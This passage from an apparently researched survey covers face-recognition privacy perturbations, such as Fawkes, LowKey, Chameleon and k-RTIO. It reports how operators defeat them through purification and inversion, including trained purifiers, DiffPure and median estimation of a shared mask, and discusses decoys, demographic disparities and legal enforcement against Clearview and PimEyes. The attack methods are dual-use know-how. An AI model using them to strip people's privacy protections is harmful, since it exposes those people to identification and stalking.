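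Zhang and colleagues made the noise coarser by changing the surrogates, the recognisers used to compute it, instead of filtering the noise. Adversarial training makes a recogniser rely more on coarse features, so noise computed on it is also coarser. They combined a surrogate given strong adversarial training, which produced low-frequency noise, with one given light adversarial training, which added middle frequencies. With a budget of 16/255, the combined noise stopped 96.9% of photographs from matching another picture of the same person, and 95.9% after compression at quality 50. In the same test, LowKey's success rate fell from 83.4% to 78.7% after compression.

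The recogniser in that test was trained on the same photo collection as the surrogates, so it was an easy target. On Face++, the combined noise succeeded on 70.2% of pictures without compression and 69.6% at quality 50. Switching to an unfamiliar recogniser therefore lowered the success rate far more than compression did.

### Resizing before and after upload

A website that shrinks an uploaded photograph resamples it before the operator's system does so again. None of these studies sent protected pictures through a social network, so the nearest evidence is LowKey's weaker performance on large photographs. Cherepanova and colleagues think unknown detection, alignment and rescaling steps affect large pictures more, and they advise using LowKey on smaller ones. A face 900 pixels wide shrinks about eightfold to fit a 112-pixel crop, which removes most fine noise.

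The probe's resolution also matters. In the same test on large photographs, the Amazon service's top-fifty success fell from 32.5% to 19% when the probes were small, like faces from a low-resolution security camera.

A user who knows the size at which a website stores pictures can shrink the photograph to that size before computing the noise. This may avoid one round of resampling, although the site may still compress the file. The operator's front end will also resample the face when it aligns it, so the software has to account for alignment when computing the noise.

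## Whether someone who knows the scheme can undo it

Resizing, alignment and compression weaken perturbations by accident. An operator who knows that some photographs carry perturbations can process the photographs to remove the noise, a technique researchers call purification.

How well an operator can remove the protective noise depends on what they have. The published description of a method shows what kind of noise to expect. An operator who can also run the tool on other people's photographs can make any number of pairs of clean and protected pictures and train a network on them to remove the noise. An operator who has a user's exact noise, or the secret key that generates it, can subtract it.

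Developers seldom test against operators who train their recognition models on a tool's output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write in their survey that informed countermeasures are "where protection claims most often collapse," yet they found that researchers had tested most protections mainly against static or weakly adaptive adversaries. For example, *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* tests FaceCloak's reusable mask only against added noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast.

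### Purification without knowledge of the scheme

The simplest purifiers are Gaussian blurring, JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. All three work only if the noise is finer than the facial features the recogniser needs. Chow and colleagues found that they had little effect on Chameleon's masks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that perturbations cannot reliably protect faces in photographs. They object to the perturbations' short life and to the usual optimisation, and argue that no perturbation can fool every recogniser and that ordinary processing damages perturbations. They tested Fawkes, OPOM's reusable masks and the makeup method AMT-GAN. Mild JPEG compression, at quality 90, clearly weakened Fawkes and OPOM but not AMT-GAN. Added Gaussian noise weakened all three, though AMT-GAN only slightly. The Gaussian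 noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 levels out of 255 and three times OPOM's budget. An operator who added that much noise to every picture would probably lose accuracy on clean ones.

Most of the protected pictures also still matched their originals on Amazon's service and Face++. This is good evidence against those three methods, but it doesn't show that every perturbation must fail. The alignment-aware version of SSM-Attack later protected most pictures on Face++. Wang, Zhang and colleagues assume an operator with ready-made recognisers, so their experiments provide little evidence about one who knows the scheme.

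PerceptFace, a synthetic-face alternative, separates the features that identify a person from attributes such as hair and background, changes the identifying features, and generates a similar-looking face with a new identity. Friends are supposed to recognise the person from the overall impression, including clothes, build and setting. The image contains no added noise that purification could remove. But PerceptFace has a public interface, so an operator could run other people's faces through it and try to train a network that maps the new identities back to the old ones. The tests of ready-made recognisers do not cover that attack.

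A more powerful kind of general purifier uses a diffusion model. DiffPure, published in 2022, first adds random noise z to a protected picture x′:

x_t = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

It then runs the model's denoising steps to get a clean-looking picture. The model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to leave out details that don't belong in one. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. If a is too high, the perturbation survives, and if it is too low, the model may generate a different face.

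Suppose a is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 16 levels out of 255 then has a size of about 0.12, while the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the perturbation is hard to detect in a single pixel. Averaging over a patch 20 pixels wide reduces the random noise to about 0.016, and a perturbation with the same value throughout the patch stands out. The denoiser may keep it if it looks like a plausible shadow or skin tone. A coarse perturbation therefore probably resists this kind of purification better than a fine one.

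Some protection withstands general purifiers. *AEGIS* (2025) perturbs three-dimensional face avatars, not photographs, and applies 49 transformations to them, including denoising, face restoration and super-resolution (adding detail to small pictures). For the version that best preserves appearance, recognition verified the person in 4.83% of cases on average, and in 15.0% after a full sequence of purification steps. None of the listed transformations involves training on *AEGIS*'s own output.

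Sequences of ordinary image operations can weaken protection more than single ones. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested perturbations meant to stop software from editing a portrait or making it talk. One method, DF-RAP, is designed to survive the compression that social networks apply. Protection was measured by the similarity (SSIM) between edits of the protected pictures and edits of the clean originals, with higher values meaning weaker protection. JPEG compression followed by halving the picture's size raised DF-RAP's SSIM from 0.51 to 0.88, a failure that a test of compression alone would have missed. The paper did not test perturbations against face recognition, which may respond differently.

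### Training on the tool's own output

An operator who can run the tool doesn't have to guess what the noise looks like. *FaceGuard* (2020) trains a network P to predict the perturbation in a picture, then subtracts the prediction:

x_pure = x′ − P(x′)

It also keeps the predicted perturbation small, so that the network doesn't redraw the face.

In *PuFace*, Wen (2024) applied the idea of a trained purifier to Fawkes and LowKey. Wen assumed an operator who can run the public tools on other people's photographs but has no clean pictures of the user. The purifier was a 30-layer network trained on 10,000 celebrity pictures and their Fawkes versions. At Wen's reported speed of four pictures in 75 seconds, making those versions would take about 52 hours on a personal computer with one graphics processor.

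With c as the cloak and f as a recogniser, the training objective is

minimise E[‖P(x + 5c) − x‖² + ‖f(P(x + 5c)) − f(x)‖₁]

where E is the average over the training pictures. The first term makes the purified picture resemble the original, and the second makes its embedding resemble the original's. The factor of 5 exaggerates the cloaks during training only. When Wen trained on cloaks of normal strength, Fawkes still protected users 83.21% of the time in one test, but with cloaks at least five times as strong the rate dropped to about 4%. The likely reason is that a normal cloak changes pixels so little that a network can do well on the first term by leaving the picture alone. Five times the change gives 25 times the squared error, so doing nothing becomes costly.

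Wen tested the purifier on FaceScrub, with each of 20 celebrities as the user. The operator purified every gallery picture, cloaked or not, and then tried to identify clean probes. The table shows results for a nearest-neighbour search with a recogniser trained on the VGGFace2 dataset. The last column shows how often the operator correctly identified everyone else in the Fawkes test.

| Processing of the gallery | Fawkes protection | LowKey protection | Accuracy for other people |
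|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 77.8% | 99.5% |
| MagNet (trained to remove random noise) | 78.8% | 57.3% | 92.3% |
| Pixel deflection (swaps nearby pixels, then smooths) | 85.9% | 56.3% | 99.4% |
| Super-resolution | 96.8% | 77.2% | 99.3% |
| Defense-GAN (rebuilds the face with a generator) | 91.2% | 67.2% | 99.4% |
| *PuFace* | 3.3% | 0.9% | 99.7% |

The four general methods left most of the protection in place, but the network trained on Fawkes pictures removed nearly all of it. That network was trained without any LowKey pictures, so the two tools' noise must be similar enough for one purifier to work on both.

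Average protection fell from 69.84% to 7.61% across two recognisers, three ways of using them and both tools. Accuracy for other people dropped by at most 1.9 percentage points and often rose slightly. More than 20% of the protection remained in three of the twelve combinations. All three paired a tool with a recogniser it had used as a surrogate, a match that a user can seldom count on.

In Wen's set-up, the pictures were cropped to 112 pixels square before the tools cloaked them, so the purifier received the noise without further resizing. An operator with scraped photographs would have to train on pictures that had been through similar resizing and compression. That would take more work, but the operator could copy those steps with the same tool.

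Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes against an operator who knew its surrogate model, but not against one who trained a purifier on Fawkes's output. Wen's results suggest that an operator gains more from access to the tool than from knowing its surrogate.

### Learned inversion and a keyed defence

*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of restoring protected faces on LFW, a dataset of news photographs. DiffPure needs only a model of ordinary pictures. CycleGAN learns to translate between clean and protected pictures without needing both versions of any one picture. BINN, an invertible neural network, learns from matching pairs of clean and protected pictures. The table gives the protection rate after each method, meaning the share of pictures that face recognition still fails to identify. ARFP is the paper's own defence.

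| Restoration | What the operator needs | Fawkes | Chameleon | ARFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | A model of ordinary pictures | 23.1% | 70.0% | 93.4% |
| CycleGAN | Separate clean and protected pictures | 18.4% | 32.0% | 86.5% |
| BINN | Matching pairs | 10.1% | 22.0% | 91.2% |

Chameleon's protection falls as the operator's information improves, though its results vary too much to separate the last two methods clearly. The comparison doesn't include Fawkes's rate before restoration, so some of Fawkes's low scores may come from poor transfer to the recognisers, which would leave little for restoration to undo. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also don't report how much restoration harms recognition of clean photographs, which matters to an operator who can't tell which pictures contain noise.

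The adversary described has no access to the user's key or to the internal workings of the protection. But training BINN requires matching pairs, and an operator would normally have to run the protection tool to get them. The attack is therefore better suited to a public tool than a secret one.

ARFP generates noise that depends on the photograph, a secret key of 256 bits and a random number that changes the result. The researchers train the protector G against a restorer A, which doesn't have the key, and together with a recovery network R, which does. The two sides take turns. The restorer learns to minimise L(x, A(G(x, k, m))), its error in reconstructing the original x, where k is the key and m the random number. The protector and the recovery network then learn to minimise

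‖x − R(G(x, k, m), k, m)‖₁ − λ · L(x, A(G(x, k, m)))

The first term is the error of authorised recovery, with a minus sign so that the protector scores better when the restorer does badly. Other terms push the embedding away from the user's and keep the random number readable in the picture.

Training against a restorer contributed most of ARFP's resistance. Protection after the BINN attack was 24.5% with the key alone, 41.2% with restorer training alone, and 91.2% with both. The researchers trained a new restoration network for the evaluation, which is fairer than reusing the one that ARFP had learned to defeat. But the designs they cite for the training restorer and for BINN are both invertible networks. An operator with the released tool could try a different design, or a diffusion model trained on ARFP's output.

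Changing one bit of the key cut the SSIM of the authorised restoration from 0.94 to 0.38. This shows that R needs the right key, but other restorers might not, because an operator could train one that takes no key.

The readable random number can reveal tampering. Its bit error rate was 1.2% in untouched pictures and about 50%, no better than guessing, after purification with BINN or DiffPure. But the user would need to see the purified copy to check it, and an operator has no reason to publish one.

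### Estimating a shared mask

Keeping a mask secret works poorly if every picture uses the same one. Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021), in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, studied people who store photographs with an online service that runs recognition on them. Their first method, UEP, computes one mask for many pictures. It reduced the share of celebrities that the commercial service Clarifai recognised from 87% to under 6%, while leaving the faces recognisable to people.

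The researchers then took the side of the service, which has only the protected pictures and knows that they share a mask. To estimate the mask, it takes the median value at each pixel position over several pictures. The service then inverts this median picture, so that light becomes dark, and blends it with a protected photograph. If δ is the mask, m is the median face without the mask and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a blend with weights of 0.48 and 0.52 gives approximately

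0.48(x + δ) + 0.52(1 − m − δ) = 0.48x − 0.52m − 0.04δ + 0.52

The face keeps 48% of its contrast, but only 4% of the mask remains (with its sign reversed). A blurry negative of the median face is left over as well. (UEP actually adds its mask on a transformed brightness scale, so the cancellation is less exact.)

With five pictures that had the same mask, Clarifai recognised about 60% of the faces, and with ten it recognised 70%. It reached 80.5% with 35 pictures if the service could tell when it had the right answer and adjust the weights for each photograph.

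This result matters for Chameleon and FaceCloak, although their masks may be harder to estimate. UEP uses one mask for different people, whose faces tend to cancel out in the median, whereas a personal mask always appears with the same face. However, FaceCloak allows changes of up to 32 levels in some areas, which would make its mask easier to find there.

Chow and colleagues' argument that an outsider cannot reproduce a Chameleon mask offers limited reassurance, because the median attack needs only a rough estimate of the mask and BINN weakened Chameleon's protection without reproducing it.

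### A different secret for every picture

Rajabi and colleagues' answer to the median attack was k-RTIO, which gives each photograph its own overlay. The software uses a secret key and the photograph's file name or other identifier to choose k pictures, typically three or four, from a set of about 30. It cuts them into blocks, shuffles the blocks and averages the results. The protected photograph is

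x′ = αx + (1 − α) · (average of the shuffled pictures)

With the recommended α of 0.45, more than half of the resulting image comes from the overlay, so the change is obvious. Only someone with the key and the source pictures can regenerate the overlay and subtract it. Even ten source pictures cut into 12 blocks each give more than 10³¹ possible overlays.

At that strength and with small blocks, Clarifai recognised fewer than 7% of the faces it had recognised before. The median attack doesn't work because the pictures have no mask in common. Blurring, median filtering and conversion to greyscale did not improve recognition by DeepFace much either.

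The researchers also tested the scheme against an operator who knows the set of source pictures but not the key. They retrained a network on clean and protected images, and it then classified 68.5% of clean images and 32.1% of protected ones correctly. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on clean images, which had been 65.4%. The images came from TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 categories of everyday things, so the test doesn't show how well a retrained face recogniser would do, though accuracy on protected images was already nearly half that on clean ones.

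Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not include k-RTIO in their restoration tests. They did test an operator who trains against a keyed method, ARFP, but it hides its noise far better than k-RTIO and works differently. Rajabi and colleagues themselves suggest two attacks that they did not carry out. An operator might use the visible structure of the overlay to work out how the blocks were shuffled, or find a filter that makes the face recognisable without reconstructing the overlay.

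The number of possible keys says little about either attack. Photo software can remove camera grain without knowing the exact grain in advance, because it has learned how photographs differ from grain. A purifier can be trained in the same way on pictures protected with thousands of random keys:

minimise E[‖P(G(x, k)) − x‖²]

where the average is over both photographs and keys. The network learns to remove whatever the different noise patterns have in common. A key hinders it only if the protected picture leaves real doubt about what the original face looked like to a recogniser. The user's friends, meanwhile, must have no such doubt.

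Like Chameleon, *ErasableMask* adds protection that is designed to be removable. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that its erasing mechanism succeeds more than 90% of the time. If such an eraser works without a separate secret for each user, anyone who obtains a copy can use it on everyone's pictures.

### What anyone can guarantee

Encryption comes with precise statements about what an adversary without the key can learn. Rajabi and colleagues write that perturbation-based defences, including their own, cannot yet offer provable guarantees. They attribute this to the requirement that people must still recognise the picture, which makes it hard to measure how much information it reveals.

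Zhang, Yang and colleagues include a mathematical proposition about ARFP, but it proves little about how well the method resists inversion. If h is the embedding of the original face and z is the protected picture, the estimate of h with the smallest average squared error is E[h | z], the average embedding of all the originals that could have produced z. The remaining error depends on how uncertain h is once the operator has seen z. This is true of any protection method, including one that doesn't work, and the proposition doesn't quantify the uncertainty for ARFP. The researchers themselves say that it doesn't prove resistance to inversion.

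Methods that replace the face allow stronger guarantees. The k-same family, which Rajabi and colleagues describe, swaps each face for an average of the k most similar faces. If k people all receive the same averaged face and each is equally likely to be the one in the photograph, no recogniser, including any the operator builds later, can pick the right person from the face alone more than 1/k of the time, or 10% for k = 10. However, friends usually can't recognise the person either. The game-theoretic method of Oh and colleagues keeps the face recognisable, but its bound holds only for a known recogniser and a fixed list of countermeasures.

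### Replying to a purifier

A user who knows the operator's purifier P can include it in the calculation and

maximise D(f(P(x + δ)), f(x)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

LowKey designs its perturbation to survive a blur, and ARFP's training applies a similar idea to a learned restorer. Planning for an expected attack can work for a probe that the operator will process once and discard, or for photographs that the user has not yet posted. ARFP reached 91.2% against BINN, which is the sort of attack its designers expected.

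*PuFace* cleans a gallery that the operator has already collected, so a tool the user adopts later cannot protect those pictures. The same is true of the Chameleon pictures in the restoration tests. In Rajabi and colleagues' setting, the user could replace a stored album with newly protected versions, but this would help only if the service had kept no copies of the old ones.

When protection depends on a secret, the risk that someone will undo it grows after a photograph is posted. If a user puts the same mask on every photograph, each new one gives the operator more data for estimating the mask, and a good estimate also lets the operator remove it from pictures posted years earlier. Using a separate overlay for each picture avoids this, but k-RTIO generates all the overlays from one key. Someone who steals that key and the set of source pictures can restore every photograph protected with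 them, and changing the key afterwards protects only new photographs.

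## Photographs the user does not control, and the role of law

Most published tests measure how often noise hides a photograph. But a person stays unidentified only if every photograph that could lead to their name escapes the search. If photograph i matches a stranger's snapshot with probability pᵢ, and the photographs succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of them matches is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

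Two invented cases show how quickly this product falls. One person has 20 perturbed photographs online, each of which escapes matching 90% of the time. The chance that all 20 escape is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Another person has five clean photographs, each of which matches 60% of the time. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. For someone with all 25 photographs, the chance of at least one match is 99.9%, and deleting the five clean ones would only reduce it to 88%.

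Photographs of one person do not succeed or fail independently, because they show the same face, often carry noise from the same tool, and in any one search are compared with the same probe by the same recogniser. Suppose each photograph escapes 99% of the time against four recognisers out of five, and 54% of the time against the fifth. The average is still 90%, but all 20 photographs now escape together about 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.99²⁰, plus almost nothing from the fifth recogniser). If the photographs always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 90%. The protection rate per photograph is therefore a poor guide to how well the person is protected unless someone also measures how the failures cluster.

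Correlation can also help the person with clean photographs, because a searcher's badly blurred snapshot may match none of the five. If the five photographs always matched or failed together, the chance of at least one match would be 60% instead of 99%. But a searcher can take another snapshot, and PimEyes lets people upload up to five photographs at once.

In an experiment in *FoggySight*, users who could perturb all their photographs in the gallery appeared among the top hundred results in about 10% of searches. The rate rose sharply when they could perturb only three-quarters of them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues later found a similar effect from a single unperturbed photograph.

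### Where the other photographs come from

Old posts are the most obvious source of photographs the user does not control. Deleting a post or removing a name tag does not erase a link between face and name that an operator has already recorded. Friends upload group pictures, and the people in them may never find out. Employers put portraits on staff pages, and these are especially useful for identification because they usually appear next to a full name.

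Users have even less control over official photographs. A passport office is unlikely to accept a digitally altered portrait, and police take their own photographs of people they arrest. In the United States, some arrest photographs become public records. Street cameras mostly supply probes, although an operator can also build a gallery from their footage. The user can't perturb any of these pictures and can at most ask whoever holds them to remove them or limit their use.

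### Crowding out clean photographs

Ivan Evtimov, Pascal Sturmfels and Tadayoshi Kohno designed *FoggySight* in 2020 for people whose clean photographs are already in a gallery. Other users, called protectors, perturb pictures of themselves so that the embeddings land near the protected person's. A search for that person then returns the protectors' pictures ahead of the clean ones. The Fawkes team's decoy accounts work the same way, except that the user runs the decoy account alone.

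Protectors compute decoys with the usual targeted method, moving their own photographs towards an embedding chosen for the protected person. Evtimov and colleagues compared several ways of choosing that target on 19 people with 50 photographs each, using the same recogniser for the decoys and the search. When they used one photograph of the protected person as the target for every decoy, a real picture of that person still came first in 80% to 90% of searches, probably because a new snapshot often landed closer to one of the person's other photographs. Choosing a random photograph as the target for each decoy reduced the figure to about 20%. Using the average of all the person's embeddings was less effective at keeping real pictures out of first place, but needed fewer decoys to clear most of them from a longer list of results.

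Protectors with access to the operator's recogniser needed two to four decoys for each clean photograph. Those without it needed far more. In a test on Microsoft's Azure service, the correct identification rate fell below 10% only with 36 decoys per clean photograph and a perturbation budget of 0.5 standard deviations of the picture's colour values. If that standard deviation were 60 levels, the budget would allow changes of 30 levels, nearly twice the common limit of 16. The test predates the January 2021 announcement that Azure had become robust to Fawkes, so the figure may no longer hold.

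The ratio is a problem for any community that tries this. If every member has 30 clean photographs online and wants protection, they need an average of 1,080 decoys each, so members must post an average of 1,080 altered pictures each. In the experiment, each photograph was used 18 times, with different noise for each of the other people, which on a real account would mean posting the same picture over and over.

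Decoys also hide people less well from a patient searcher than from an automatic system. When decoys aimed at random photographs, at least one real picture of the protected person still appeared in the top hundred results of every search. Evtimov and colleagues think this matters little because the results contain so many other people that the searcher can't be confident who is in the snapshot. But the decoys still look like the protectors, so a searcher who compares the faces by eye could discard most of them and pick out the right person. The researchers call the scheme "absolutely not sufficient" for people who need to prevent discovery, and recommend it for plausible deniability.

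Protectors also take a risk. If one protector supplies most of the decoys for a person, searches for that person will keep returning the protector, who may suffer any harm the searcher intended. Evtimov and colleagues therefore want the decoys spread evenly over many protectors.

### Group cloaking by a platform

A social network could assign the decoys centrally. It already holds its users' photographs, so it could choose the targets without showing anyone's embeddings to other users. It could then perturb new uploads for everyone who opts in, or by default. A browser extension or phone app could do this without a platform, but some people would run old versions and others might choose targets maliciously. Protectors could also use someone's public photographs as targets without asking.

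The platform can act only on its own site. Decoys must still compete with a clean portrait on an employer's page, and the operator may choose not to collect them. Evtimov and colleagues left detection and filtering of decoys to later work. They also doubted that operators would adopt robust recognisers, because robustness usually reduces accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues weakened that argument a year later by pairing a resistant recogniser with a more accurate one, though they did not test the combination on *FoggySight*'s decoys.

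### Unequal protection across demographic groups

A platform that perturbed everyone's pictures would also need to know whether it protected everyone equally. In *Who Wore It Best?*, Merino and King found that Fawkes protected some people better than others. They cloaked about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs at three strengths and compared them with clean photographs of the same people, using the public recogniser ArcFace and a commercial one.

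They measured protection with d-prime, the fall in the average similarity score divided by a typical standard deviation of the scores:

d′ = (μ_clean − μ_cloaked) / √((σ²_clean + σ²_cloaked) / 2)

The table gives the values at the strongest setting. Higher numbers mean that the cloak lowered the scores more.

| Recogniser | African American men | African American women | White men | White women |
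|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 3.13 | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.10 |
| Commercial | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

African American men had the largest shift in 11 of the 12 comparisons (two recognisers, three strengths and two measures of shift). Whether white men or white women had the larger shift depended on the measure. For every group, the choice of recogniser made more difference than race or sex. On the commercial system, even the best-protected group's average score moved by less than one standard deviation.

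These are shifts in scores, and Merino and King don't report how many people dropped below a match threshold or establish why the groups differ. Their result applies only to Fawkes, and they note that tests of other tools mostly feature people with lighter skin. The result also doesn't show that cloaking protects Black people from false matches, because they concentrated on photographs of the same person. False matches lead to wrongful arrests like that of Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant.

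### Face search in 2026

Clearview AI's gallery has grown from about three billion photographs in early 2020 to more than 70 billion, according to the company description in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI Biometrics News*. The company sells searches to public and private clients that work in national security or criminal law enforcement, according to the summary of the Upper Tribunal case *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025).

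The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* includes two of Clearview's American customers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $9.2 million contract in September 2025. Customs and Border Protection has a $225,000 contract, which reporters described in February 2026. That contract suggests that the agency's analysts will use face search in everyday intelligence work as well as in specific investigations.

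Clearview is also testing InquiryIQ, an AI assistant that searches the web for an identified person's addresses, employers, aliases and associates, according to a WIRED report relayed in Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. Clearview says it has not released the prototype to police and that people would have to verify the results. If it works, a single unprotected photograph with a name attached will reveal more about a person than it used to.

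Anyone can buy a subscription to PimEyes, a face search engine. In August 2026, it advertised a gallery of more than 10 billion images, results in under five seconds, and subscriptions with 75, 125 or unlimited searches a day. It also advertised an accuracy of 99.5% in one place and 98% in another, without saying how it measured either. Subscribers can set alerts for new pictures of a face. A user could set one for their own face to find pictures that friends or employers have posted, but a stalker could also set one for the user's face. PimEyes offers an opt-out, but it covers only PimEyes's own search engine.

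### The European ban and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban, in Article 5(1)(e), covers both selling and using such systems, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it targets the steps before recognition, while another provision deals with recognition itself. The ban would therefore stop an operator from scraping everyone's holiday pictures to build a gallery, but its wording doesn't cover a passport authority that searches its own records.

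PimEyes looks like an obvious target for the ban, but it was still online in October 2026, when Köver (2026) reported on the ban's enforcement in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"). Each member state had to name an authority to enforce the Act, and Germany named the Bundesnetzagentur, its network regulator, only in the summer of 2026. The agency had received one complaint about PimEyes. It can open an investigation without a complaint, but it would not tell Köver whether it had opened one. Germans could still buy 75 searches a day for €32.90 a month.

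Köver thinks PimEyes very probably relies on the technology that the Act prohibits, but no authority had ruled on this. The agency refused to comment and may already have been investigating. Her report establishes that the service was still available to German customers 20 months into the ban.

Older privacy law has had similar trouble with Clearview. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph becomes biometric data when software extracts an embedding from it, and processing such data is illegal unless one of ten exceptions applies. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová counts €107 million in European fines against the company and concludes that Europe doesn't enforce its regulations. Greece's data protection authority ordered Clearview to delete its data and stop processing, but could not serve the decision on the company, which has no representative in the EU.

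The UK regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that UK data protection law covers automatically collecting and storing faces for someone else's later use, even if nobody is actively watching the people concerned. Clearview appealed again, and on 19 October 2026, more than four years after the fine, the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on whether the law applied (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

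### What law and perturbation can each reach

Despite this record, law can reach photographs that noise cannot. The table compares them.

| Photographs or operator | Perturbation | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the user has yet to post | Works until the operator has a recogniser that resists it | Works if the operator complies or a regulator can force it to |
| Copies already in a gallery | No effect, though decoys may crowd them out | A regulator can order deletion |
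| Uploads by friends and employers | Works only if they or the platform apply it | Can apply whoever posted them |
| Passport and police photographs | No effect | The scraping ban doesn't cover official records; other rules may |
| A stranger's snapshot | No effect on the snapshot | Can restrict the search service |
| Operators abroad or in hiding | Works as well as against any other operator | Difficult to enforce |

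The second row is the most important for anyone who has been online for years. A deletion order removes clean and perturbed copies together, and a better recogniser can't recover them. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. No perturbation tool has threatened an operator to that extent. However, a user can perturb a picture immediately, without waiting for a court to settle who has jurisdiction.

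Evtimov and colleagues suggest combining the two by requiring face search companies to disclose their recognisers. Protectors could then compute decoys on the right network and would need two to four per clean photograph instead of 36. A company could still switch to another recogniser after scraping the decoys, so the law would have to require disclosure of every replacement, and the community would have to post new decoys each time. The proposal also depends on companies obeying the law, and a government that can make a company disclose its recogniser could probably make it delete the photographs.
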